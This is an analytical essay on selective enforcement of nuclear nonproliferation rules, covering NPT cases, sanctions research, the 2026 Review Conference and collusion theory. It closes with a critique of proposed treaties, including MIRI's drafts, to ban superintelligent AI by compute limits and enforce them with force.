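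The legal explanation rests on a moral argument. In return for promising not to build nuclear weapons, a member of the NPT gets access to nuclear trade and some confidence that its neighbours are not arming. If it then builds a bomb in secret, it has taken those benefits and deceived the states that relied on its word. India, Israel and Pakistan made no such promise, and their neighbours could see that. Many legal scholars regard breaking a commitment as a worse offence than the same conduct by a state that never made one.

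The record partly supports this explanation. Every state that Israel or the United States has bombed over a nuclear programme was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Israel bombed Iraq's reactor although the IAEA had not found Iraq in breach, and nobody attacked North Korea, which broke its safeguards obligations while it was a member.

The danger a state poses also does not depend on whether it signed the treaty. Pakistan had no obligations under it, yet Khan's network supplied centrifuges to three of the states in the table. Punishing members more heavily than non-members makes staying out more attractive, unless staying out carries its own penalty. For decades that penalty was the loss of nuclear trade. The Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcing Compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2005) called for the three non-parties to accept the same obligations as the five recognised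 nuclear powers, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exception gave India access to nuclear trade without requiring it to do so.

### Kaplow's measure of a state's intentions

NPT membership is only one sign of how far a state supports the nonproliferation system. Kaplow's conference paper *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* uses 22 agreements on nuclear weapons, safeguards and the security of nuclear material, and argues that the ones a state joins show its support for the whole system. If a state that has joined many of them starts a weapons programme, other governments may think that diplomacy will work, and that its bomb would be less dangerous if diplomacy failed. They then have less reason to impose sanctions or attack.

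Membership in a single treaty shows only whether a state joined. With three treaties, each stricter than the last, states can show four levels of support by joining none, one, two or all three. Kaplow turned each state's treaty memberships into a yearly score, using a statistical method that political scientists developed to place legislators from left to right by their votes. The method lets some treaties count for more than others and distinguishes a state that had no treaties to join from one that refused them.

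He then paired every state that had a weapons programme or an arsenal with every possible enforcer for each year from 1957 to 2001, which gave about 30,000 observations. Enforcers threatened or imposed sanctions in about 0.6 per cent of them. They attacked nuclear facilities or considered doing so in about 0.1 per cent, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps's list. The table converts Kaplow's estimates into multipliers. A figure of 2 means that the factor doubles the odds, and 0.5 that it halves them, with the other factors held constant.

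| Factor | Odds of sanctions | Odds of an attack, carried out or considered |
|---|---|---|
| One point more on Kaplow's score | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Target belongs to the NPT | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Target has a nuclear-armed ally | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| One point more of agreement with the enforcer in UN votes | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Each further year of the programme | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| Target already has nuclear weapons | 7.7 | No clear effect |

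Three of the four explanations have some support here. A state is less likely to be punished if it votes with the enforcer or has a nuclear-armed ally. An NPT member that seeks the bomb is much more likely to be punished, at least with sanctions; the effect on attacks was statistically significant in only one of Kaplow's four versions of the test. Joining the treaty also raises a state's score, which offsets part of the added risk. The evidence does not support the idea that a finished bomb protects a state, since nuclear-armed states faced more sanctions and no clear drop in planned attacks. The 1998 sanctions on India and Pakistan probably account for some of the increase in sanctions.

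Among pairs of states with at least a modest risk, moving from a low score to a high one cut the predicted chance of sanctions by about 9 percentage points and of an attack by about 10. When Kaplow tested his model on data he had held back, it was right in 63 per cent of the cases where it predicted sanctions. Adding the score raised that figure by about 13 points, whereas adding NPT membership alone lowered it. His book chapter *Enforcement* (2022) keeps the main result.

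The score is less useful for explaining the treatment of the states that critics complain about most. In 1990 only four countries scored lower than India, which fits the sanctions India faced in 1998 but not the exception it received in 2008. Joining agreements may also partly reflect a general friendliness to the West that votes at the United Nations do not capture. The number of observations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only 11 states with weapons programmes faced the kind of sanctions Kaplow counted, and the data on attacks come from only 15 pairs of states. He found no significant effect on attacks that actually took place. The data also end in 2001, before the invasion of Iraq, the raid on Syria and both wars with Iran.

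### Two allies that had to stop

South Korea began secret nuclear weapons research in the early 1970s, when it had reason to doubt American protection. Nixon had told Asian allies to do more for their own defence, and in 1971 he withdrew one of the two American infantry divisions in the country, about 20,000 troops. President Park Chung-hee arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. India's nuclear test in 1974 led American officials to examine such purchases more closely, and by early 1975 they thought South Korea could have a few weapons within ten years.

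South Korea ratified the NPT that April, under pressure from Canada as well as the United States, but kept the French contract. In June Park told the Washington Post that his country would build its own bomb if it lost American nuclear protection. The United States held up financing for a power reactor that South Korea wanted and warned that the whole relationship was at risk. South Korea cancelled the French plant in January 1976, and Park suspended the weapons work by the end of the year.

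Taiwan started earlier, after China's first test in 1964, and took longer to stop. It bought a research reactor from Canada of the same type that made the plutonium for India's test. Early in 1973 it gave up buying a plutonium separation plant from West Germany because the United States objected, and its scientists built a small laboratory instead. In September 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised Washington that Taiwan would not separate plutonium. The Americans doubted him, and in 1977 they made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and shut the reactor for a time.

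In 1979 the United States moved its embassy from Taipei to Beijing, and a year later it ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. It kept its leverage by continuing to sell Taiwan arms. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a CIA informant who was deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear institute, left for the United States with evidence of a new plutonium separation plant. Within weeks Washington made Taiwan close the plant and the reactor permanently.

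These cases show that Washington does not always spare its friends, though it punishes them differently from its enemies. Washington threatened to withhold loans, arms and protection from South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea kept its alliance after it complied. Taiwan lost its defence treaty because Washington recognised Beijing, but it could still buy American arms. Neither had to fear that giving up the bomb would make an American attack more likely, a fear that kept Iran and North Korea from trusting American offers.

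Political scientists disagree about why the United States came to oppose even its friends' nuclear programmes. Before China's test it had been more selective about which ones it opposed, and some officials under Eisenhower were willing to let certain allies arm. Nicholas Miller attributes the change to fear, first after China's test and again after India's, that one state's bomb would lead others to build their own. Andrew Coe, reviewing Miller's book in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, gives more weight to the Soviet Union. He argues that if the United States had let its friends arm, Moscow would have let its own friends do the same, and both superpowers would have lost influence. In South Korea's case, American officials did worry that the Soviet Union or China would respond by arming North Korea.

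Either account only partly explains the treatment of Israel. Nixon reached his understanding with Golda Meir in 1969, during what Miller calls a lull in American nonproliferation policy, which lasted until the Indian test five years later. A later president might have pressed Israel harder. But Nixon's government opposed Taiwan's purchase from West Germany during the same lull, so timing cannot fully explain why Israel was treated differently.

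### The programmes that never started

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that American sanctions work mainly by deterring states from starting a programme, so the states that Washington actually punishes are those least likely to give in. The paper's two case studies are South Korea and Taiwan.

Suppose ten states each value the bomb at 30 and expect an even chance of American sanctions if they try to build it. Six depend on American trade, aid or troops and would lose 100 if sanctioned. Their expected loss is 50, so they never start. The other four would lose only 10, so their expected loss is 5 and they go ahead. Washington sanctions all four, and none stops. The threat of sanctions has prevented six of the ten programmes, but someone who counted only the sanctions imposed would conclude that sanctions always fail.

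Miller dates the credible threat to the laws that Congress passed from 1976, which tied aid to nuclear restraint. He compared countries around the world between 1950 and 2000 and found that, after the laws, states that depended more on the United States were less likely to pursue the bomb, even after accounting for NPT membership. In his list of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, those against programmes already under way succeeded in only three of 22 cases. Two of the successes were South Korea and Taiwan, which had started before the laws and had not expected the penalty. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but in the later years he studied only Iran and Iraq did, and both depended very little on the United States.

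Sanctions fall on adversaries partly because friendly states that depended on the United States had already given up the idea of a bomb, so there was nothing to punish. Counting punished states would therefore make Washington look more partial than it was.

The reviewers of Miller's book accepted most of this but doubted that the laws alone were responsible. Julia Macdonald pointed out that the suppliers' group began restricting nuclear exports at about the same time. Fuhrmann noted that the NPT had come into force only six years before the laws, too short a gap to separate their effects statistically. Jayita Sarkar objected that a policy with so many exemptions, including the one for Pakistan, was hardly across the board.

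Another difficulty is that Miller's measure counts American troops as dependence, but they also provide protection. A state that hosts them may feel safe enough not to want a bomb, whatever it thinks of sanctions. Miller would reply that the troops were there before 1976 and dependence made the difference only afterwards. That is a fair point, but South Korea began its programme as troops left and ended it under threat of losing more, which suggests that protection and punishment worked together.

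Coe also disputed Miller's view that sanctions are more effective than rewards. France and Pakistan took American inducements and continued their nuclear programmes, but each expected to receive the inducements whether or not it stopped. Their cases are therefore weak evidence about rewards that depend on compliance, such as those Libya received. Jacob (2023), a dissertation on Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran, found that sanctions had sometimes helped to end a programme by limiting its resources or changing the government's reasons for wanting it.

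### How far each factor carries

Of the four explanations, dependence on the United States goes furthest in explaining whether a threat short of war can stop a programme. But such a threat works only if Washington is willing to enforce it, and alignment affects that willingness. Pakistan depended heavily on American arms in the 1980s, as South Korea had in 1975. But Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets in Afghanistan, while it needed nothing from South Korea enough to accept a Korean bomb. A state was protected if Washington needed it when its programme became an issue, which is a narrower and shorter-lived condition than friendship.

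Iran shows how much a change of alignment can alter a state's treatment. Perkovich, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, recalled that Washington tolerated the nuclear plans of its ally the Shah but not those of the government that overthrew him in 1979. American negotiators did want a veto over what the Shah did with spent fuel, but nobody talked of bombing his reactors. Iran was an NPT member both before and after the revolution, so membership does not explain the change.

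Treaty status mostly affects the form of punishment. A member's breach sends its case through the IAEA to the Security Council and makes it easier to recruit other governments for sanctions. For a non-party, enforcement depends almost entirely on what Washington and a few suppliers choose to do. A state's ability to retaliate matters last, when other means have failed and another government considers bombing. It has little effect on which states face pressure, but in nuclear cases so far it has determined which of those states are attacked.

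This order of importance rests on few cases, and they do not vary in the ways needed to test it well. Every adversary Washington has confronted over a nuclear programme since 1970 belonged to the NPT when the confrontation began, and none of the three lasting non-parties was an adversary. So one cannot tell from these cases whether Iran was punished for breaking its promises or for its hostility. South Africa comes closest to a test, because it was outside the treaty and increasingly at odds with Washington over apartheid. American sanctions from 1975 to 1982 did not stop it from building bombs. Nobody attacked it, but it was never an enemy of the kind Iran became.

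With so few cases, single decisions also have a large effect on the overall pattern. If Nixon had withheld the Phantom jets in 1969 and Israel had backed down, the only evidence that friends get lenient treatment would be Pakistan, which Washington punished for a decade, and India, which it sanctioned before relenting.

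## What other governments have learned from unequal enforcement

More than thirty states have explored building nuclear weapons at some point, but most of the NPT's 191 members never have. If selective enforcement persuaded even a few of them to start, that would do more damage than the exemptions.

A government watching from outside might resent the rule as unfair and care less about keeping it. That would lower R, the value an onlooker places on the rule in Carnegie and Carson's inequality. The government might also conclude that nobody will disarm a dangerous neighbour and want a bomb for its own protection. That motive corresponds to M, the extra value of a bomb when a neighbour has one. Resentment is easy to find in speeches, but fear is more likely to lead to a weapons programme, so we can learn more from a government's programme than from its complaints.

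### The 2026 Review Conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. The eleventh conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and closed on 22 May without a final document. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed to adopt one. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), three conferences in a row had never failed before.

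The dispute began on the opening day, when the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The United States also opposed a line in the first draft of the final document that expressed "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, replaced the line with a general appeal to all members not to attack peaceful nuclear sites. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that other states said during the talks that the American and Israeli bombing was clearly contrary to the principles of the NPT and international law.

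Criticism of Iran also shrank, to a single paragraph in brackets, which marked it as not agreed. It ended with the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the condemnation of the attacks had been removed. Viet never put the text to a decision, so no government had to block it publicly.

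Viet had also dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The last draft therefore named Iran, which has no known bomb, but not North Korea, which has dozens, or the two states that had bombed Iran. This gave Iran a strong example of selective enforcement, although Iran had in fact failed to admit inspectors and the other members had good reason to raise it.

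The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) covers the closing speeches. The American delegate called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator" that had held the other members hostage. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked it, and that the United States, Britain and France were themselves violating the treaty by refusing to disarm. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises if they did not keep their own.

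Nakamitsu also pointed out that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force. Some diplomats and experts had argued beforehand that the treaty can work without a final document, since inspections and safeguards continue. Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty's strength comes from its members' continued acceptance of it, and that the third failure has weakened the NPT.

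He is probably right about the treaty's authority, but the conferences are poor evidence that unequal enforcement makes states want the bomb. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three failed over a single regional issue. In 2022 that was Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, which had nothing to do with who may build weapons. No member announced in New York that it was leaving. Even Iran stayed in, though its UN mission said afterwards that the treaty had "no future" without disarmament.

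### What Ukraine was promised in Budapest

Governments that distrust promises of safety now cite Ukraine at least as often as Libya. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, the third-largest arsenal in the world. On 5 December 1994 it joined the NPT, and at a summit in Budapest the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum with it. They promised:

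- to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter;
- not to use economic pressure to gain advantages over it;
- to seek immediate Security Council action to help it if it suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-armed state;
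- to consult if questions arose about these commitments.

The English text calls these "assurances". None of the signatories promised to defend Ukraine with troops. Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations and American money to dismantle missiles. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders and not use force against it when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, has claimed that Russia's only obligation was not to use nuclear weapons, which the text plainly contradicts. The United States and Britain probably kept to the letter of the memorandum, because the pledge to go to the Security Council applied only if nuclear weapons were involved. In any case, Russia vetoed a resolution there deploring the invasion. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine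 to give up its nuclear weapons, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it.

The nuclear weapons Ukraine gave up might not have protected it, though the popular lesson is that they would have. The warheads were on its soil, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have found a way around the codes, but Ukraine would then have had to maintain the warheads without Russian help. The country was also close to economic collapse, and both Washington and Moscow wanted the weapons gone. If Ukraine had tried to take control of them, it would have been in the dangerous period when a state looks threatening but cannot yet retaliate.

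A usable arsenal would still have made the invasion much less likely. So a state that already has working weapons, such as North Korea, has a strong reason to keep them. A state without any learns less from the case, because it could be attacked before it finished building them.

President Volodymyr Zelensky has used the Budapest Memorandum mainly to ask for protection. In October 2024 he said he had told Donald Trump that Ukraine would need either nuclear weapons or NATO membership. He added the same day that Ukraine was not building a bomb, and the country remains in the NPT.

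Other states near Russia have reacted in a similar way. *Can we end the war against Iran and strengthen/save the NPT?* (2026), by PNND, a network of legislators who favour disarmament, cites Finland and Sweden joining NATO and Belarus giving up its nuclear-free status to host Russian weapons. The network counts these moves as setbacks for disarmament, but in each case a frightened government also chose another country's weapons over a programme of its own.

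### Talk of a bomb and actual programmes

Leaders in South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Poland have all spoken of nuclear weapons in recent years.

| State | What its leaders have said | What its nuclear programme looks like |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that it might build its own bomb if the North Korean threat grew. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, rejects the idea | A large fleet of power reactors, but no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium |
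| Saudi Arabia | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 and 2023 that it would match an Iranian bomb | No power reactor and no known enrichment plant, though it wants to enrich |
| Turkey | President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said in 2019 that he could not accept being told not to have nuclear missiles when others had them | A first power station, which Russia is building and will fuel |
| Poland | Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should look at opportunities related to nuclear weapons | No power reactor yet |

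None of the four is known to have a plant that can make weapons material, and making that material is the slowest part of building a bomb. South Korea is the most capable of them, and opinion polls there usually find about 70 per cent support for having nuclear weapons. But Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT in April 2023, three months after his remark, and in return got a new joint body through which Seoul discusses American nuclear planning. Tusk's government has been most interested in protection by French or American weapons. Threatening to build a bomb can be an easy way for an ally to get more protection, so these statements may be bargaining tactics more than plans.

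The leaders' reasons differ too. Yoon was worried about North Korea, the Saudi crown prince about Iran, and Tusk about Russia and the reliability of American protection. Only Erdoğan complained mainly about unequal rules, citing Israel. Selective enforcement also contributes to the South Korean debate, because no enforcer was able or willing to remove North Korea's arsenal. But a South Korean who wants a bomb for that reason need not care whether the NPT is fair.

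States are more likely to hedge, by developing the ability to build nuclear weapons quickly, than to openly rush to build them. Saudi Arabia says it intends to enrich uranium, and in November 2025 it and the United States announced that they had finished negotiating an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation. The same month, Washington said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Five months earlier, it had bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Iran's record gives reasons to treat it differently, but if Washington lets its friends have the technology it attacks elsewhere, more states will be able to build weapons quickly.

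Japan shows that a state can stay in that position for decades. It has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's yardstick of 8 kilograms each. All of it is under safeguards, and Japan has never built a weapon. Its restraint has depended a good deal on American protection. South Korean and Polish leaders now say they are less sure of that protection for their own countries.

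In 2024 Saudi Arabia accepted closer inspection by giving up an exemption from regular inspections for states with little nuclear material. In September 2025 it signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, and some Saudi and Pakistani comments suggested that Pakistan's nuclear weapons might protect Saudi Arabia. Neither government has published terms that settle whether they would.

### Far fewer nuclear states than forecast

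In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the fear of 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were at most seven, counting Israel's undeclared weapons and India's single test, and there are nine now.

Kennedy was warning about what would happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between his forecast and the actual number of nuclear states does not measure how much the NPT achieved. Alliances, export controls and the lack of a serious enemy also kept states from building nuclear weapons.

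The record counts against the claim that unequal enforcement alone makes nonproliferation rules break down. Nixon accepted Israel's nuclear program in 1969, Reagan overlooked Pakistan's in the 1980s, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its export rules in 2008. No other state has built a bomb in the 18 years since. North Korea, the only member to announce its withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty, did so before 2008.

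These years may not show how governments will respond in the long run. A weapons programme can take decades, governments have had less than two years to react to the first bombing of Iran, and some may start programmes in secret. *The End of Inhibition?* by Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) credits American policy with helping to keep the spread of nuclear weapons slow since 1945, but argues that the policy is becoming less effective.

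### How collusion can make unequal rules work

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's 2015 paper, *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, is the most developed explanation of why an unequal system might hold. Historians had usually treated the NPT either as a bargain, in which states gave up the bomb in exchange for benefits, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman argue that it has to be both. Most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, but a few want the bomb regardless, and the superpowers have to coerce them. The superpowers can do this only because so few states need to be coerced.

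Rival superpowers must also act together, since neither gains by restraining its allies if the other arms its own. According to Coe and Vaynman, until well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in helping some clients get nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed course after France and China got the weapons and became much harder for their patrons to manage. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation collusion because Washington and Moscow partly hid it and did it at other states' expense.

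An example with invented numbers shows how many exemptions such a system might withstand. Suppose forty states could build a bomb, four of them insist on trying, and stopping each one takes 5 units of effort. Preventing general spread is worth 60 units of effort to each superpower. Stopping four states takes 20 units, or 10 each if the superpowers share the work. Stopping all forty would take 100 each, so neither would do it. Now suppose that each exemption for a friend leads three other states to change their minds and insist on a bomb too.

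| Exemptions | States to stop | Total cost | Cost to each of two superpowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 13 | 65 | 32.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 110 | 55 |
| 7 | 25 | 125 | 62.5 |

In this example, two superpowers sharing the burden can tolerate at most six exemptions before enforcement stops being worthwhile, while one acting alone can tolerate only two. The real figures are unknown, but unequal rules can limit proliferation for a long time and then fail quickly, and losing a partner makes them fail sooner.

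Coe and Vaynman support the theory with records of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the NPT, and with data on their reactions to states that refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the system substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, an effect earlier studies had not found. In one good example of the collusion, the Soviet Union told the United States in 1977 that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and Western pressure stopped the test.

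Four reviewers discussed the paper in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), and the historian Leopoldo Nuti was the most sceptical. He thinks the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other and because Moscow feared a West German bomb, and that unruly allies mattered less. He also objects that the theory does not easily explain why both superpowers sometimes ignored a nuclear programme, as they did with India's. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 test, because West Germany had by then signed the treaty and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

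Nuti's objection weakens Coe and Vaynman's account of the motives more than their claim that collusion can limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If Moscow cared most about West Germany and did not hold India to the rule, it was enforcing the rule where a breach would have been most dangerous to itself, and West Germany never built a bomb. But this kind of enforcement does not protect states that no great power cares about, or countries whose dangerous neighbour has a protector.

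Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, asked in 2017 whether China would collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, argues that growing great-power competition is eroding the system. The Review Conference four months later only partly supports this. All five recognised nuclear powers worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft, so they still agree on protecting their own arsenals, but they disagreed about other countries' arsenals. When the conference failed, the United States proposed saving the section on improving future reviews, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked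 that too.

The change is clearest in the case of North Korea. Moscow pressed it to join the NPT in 1985. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea, and in 2026 Russian diplomats apparently got the country's name removed from the draft in New York.

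## Proposals to enforce limits on AI by force

Unequal nuclear rules lasted partly because two rival superpowers, the United States and the Soviet Union, enforced them together. The most detailed plan for banning artificial superintelligence is a treaty that would create a similar partnership, led by the United States and China. The treaty would also let its members use force against states that never joined, which the NPT does not authorise.

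### An airstrike on a rogue data centre

The best-known proposal appeared in *TIME* magazine in March 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone would die. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce an AI model. If a country outside the ban began assembling a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, others should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to announce that they would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs.

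Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing to use nuclear weapons. He answered that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the target. He wrote that if Britain, the United States and China believed a Russian data centre might wipe out their populations, they should destroy it even if they were certain that Russia would reply with nuclear weapons. He added that they should tell Russia so well in advance. In his view, unclear warnings had helped start both world wars.

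In terms of the earlier inequality, Yudkowsky claims that L, the loss from leaving the programme alone, is larger than any D, the damage from retaliation. In the worked example, a state's few warheads raised the downside of a strike to 210, against a gain of 30. With the other numbers unchanged, the strike becomes worthwhile once L rises from 100 to more than 700, and the death of everyone might well be more than seven times as bad as the loss in the example. But an enforcer has to multiply that loss by the chance that this data centre would cause it, and governments disagree widely about that chance.

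Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that a threat against a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak as a precedent, arguing that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The raid is a poor precedent because Iraq had signed the NPT and Israel had not, no treaty authorised the attack, and Iraq's weapons programme grew much larger afterwards.

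### What the two drafts would ban

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers admit that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. That November Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published MIRI's own version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which shares most of the draft's text. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

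Both drafts define ASI as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, the drafts limit the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. They prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance.

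Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By MIRI's calculation, they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, the prohibited level. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach that level in about 12 days, and Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a cluster of that size.

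By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Their owners could keep running them but could do only limited further training. The NPT made a similar allowance for the five recognised nuclear powers. The comparison is loose, because the drafts forbid ASI to every member, including the United States and China, and anyone can use openly released models. Still, a state without a large model of its own could not train one.

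The drafts also restrict research. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over four years, 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. A ban on large runs alone would soon stop working, and governments would have to watch ever smaller clusters in more countries.

### What states outside the treaty would lose

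A footnote on the book's website lists India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed the NPT, and North Korea, which withdrew from it, as states that acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty. The footnote says that an ASI built by a non-signatory would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, "and must be treated accordingly".

The drafts would close both gaps. Only members could own AI chips or chip factories that might lead to ASI if unsupervised. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to non-members. They would also have to help, or at least not obstruct, one another's "reasonable measures" to prevent ASI work in non-member states. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, four times as long as the NPT requires, but would have to hand over or disable its clusters during that time. After leaving, it could still be attacked for pursuing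 ASI.

Scher and colleagues cite the UN's 2006 sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The sanctions involved no force and, as Scher and colleagues concede, did not stop the country's nuclear programme.

The authorities would refuse chips to outsiders by default but could make exceptions, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for India. Under MIRI's version, the United States and China could each veto exceptions for the other's friends. That is a stronger safeguard than American sanctions law, which often lets the president grant waivers alone. Taiwan would need special treatment from the start, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and Beijing does not recognise it as a state. MIRI suggests that Taiwan accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

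### Who would decide

The two drafts differ most in who governs.

| Question | Draft on the book's website | MIRI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the executive council? | 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected for two years | The United States and China, which could add others |
| How does it decide? | By majority in most cases, with no veto | By consensus |
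| Who can order an inspection of a suspected site? | Any eight council members | The United States and China together |
| Who approves training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP? | A new international agency | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, both in writing |
| Who can amend the treaty? | All members, if none objects | The council |

The book's draft gives its council the same mix of seats as the Security Council but no veto. Eight states could order an inspection of an American or Chinese data centre even if both governments objected, and either government seems very unlikely to sign that.

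Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the two governments control. They argue that no agreement can work without both, and that a small council can act faster. They compare the council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that Board is much larger and its members have no veto. Because both governments would have to agree, either could block an inspection of its own sites or a friendly state's, and smaller states would have no vote.

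Members would have to register the location of every cluster above the limit within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. MIRI's version entitles the United States and China, the two governments best able to strike those sites, to everything the technical body learns, including the register. Iran already keeps inspectors out, partly on the grounds that their information could guide the next strike. MIRI also proposes concentrating chips in fewer places, partly because that would make them easier to monitor and disable.

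Sensitive sites could also get lighter inspection, with less access for foreigners. This would suit the American and Chinese armed forces, though other states with secret facilities could ask for it too. MIRI acknowledges that the agreement might suffer if governments thought this arrangement unfair.

### Force under Article XII

Article XII, nearly identical in the two drafts, lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a state, "whether a Party or a non-Party". The member needs credible evidence that the state is working towards ASI in breach of the drafts' limits, or is about to. Permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies a member must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

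Under both drafts, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits counts as an attempt to build ASI, so the evidence does not have to show what the target intends. A non-member that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could therefore be attacked even if it only wanted a better chatbot. This rule avoids the long arguments over intentions that surround nuclear hedging, but it makes much ordinary AI work a possible reason for war.

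The attacking government doesn't need approval beforehand. It judges the evidence itself, as the United States did over Iraq in 2003, and the council reviews the attack later. Under the book's draft, eight members could find that an attack was unjustified. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to that finding, so the council could not condemn either country without its consent.

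Article XII sets limits that the wars against Iraq and Iran lacked. It forbids using an attack as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory, and the attacker must publish the targets and the conditions for stopping. If a target believed these limits would hold, its risk of attack after giving up (b) would fall, and it would have more reason to comply. But it would have reason to doubt them, because NATO's campaign in Libya went beyond its mandate to protect civilians.

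Under the draft treaties, members promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or retaliate against it. This promise would bind a member whose own data centre was hit, but not a non-member. The drafts also base the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack, and members cannot sign away a non-member's rights under the Charter. The drafts' justification is that an ASI might leave nobody alive to respond, so waiting for an attack would defeat the purpose of self-defence. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but it is not what the law currently says.

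Similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. MIRI's drafters state it because they think a clear threat deters better and clear conditions make abuse harder. They cite three attacks as precedents, the Stuxnet worm and the June 2025 strikes, both against Iran, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Each targeted an NPT member without nuclear weapons. Nobody has bombed any of the four countries in the book's footnote over its nuclear weapons. The drafters caution that a precedent shows only that governments can do something, not that it will work.

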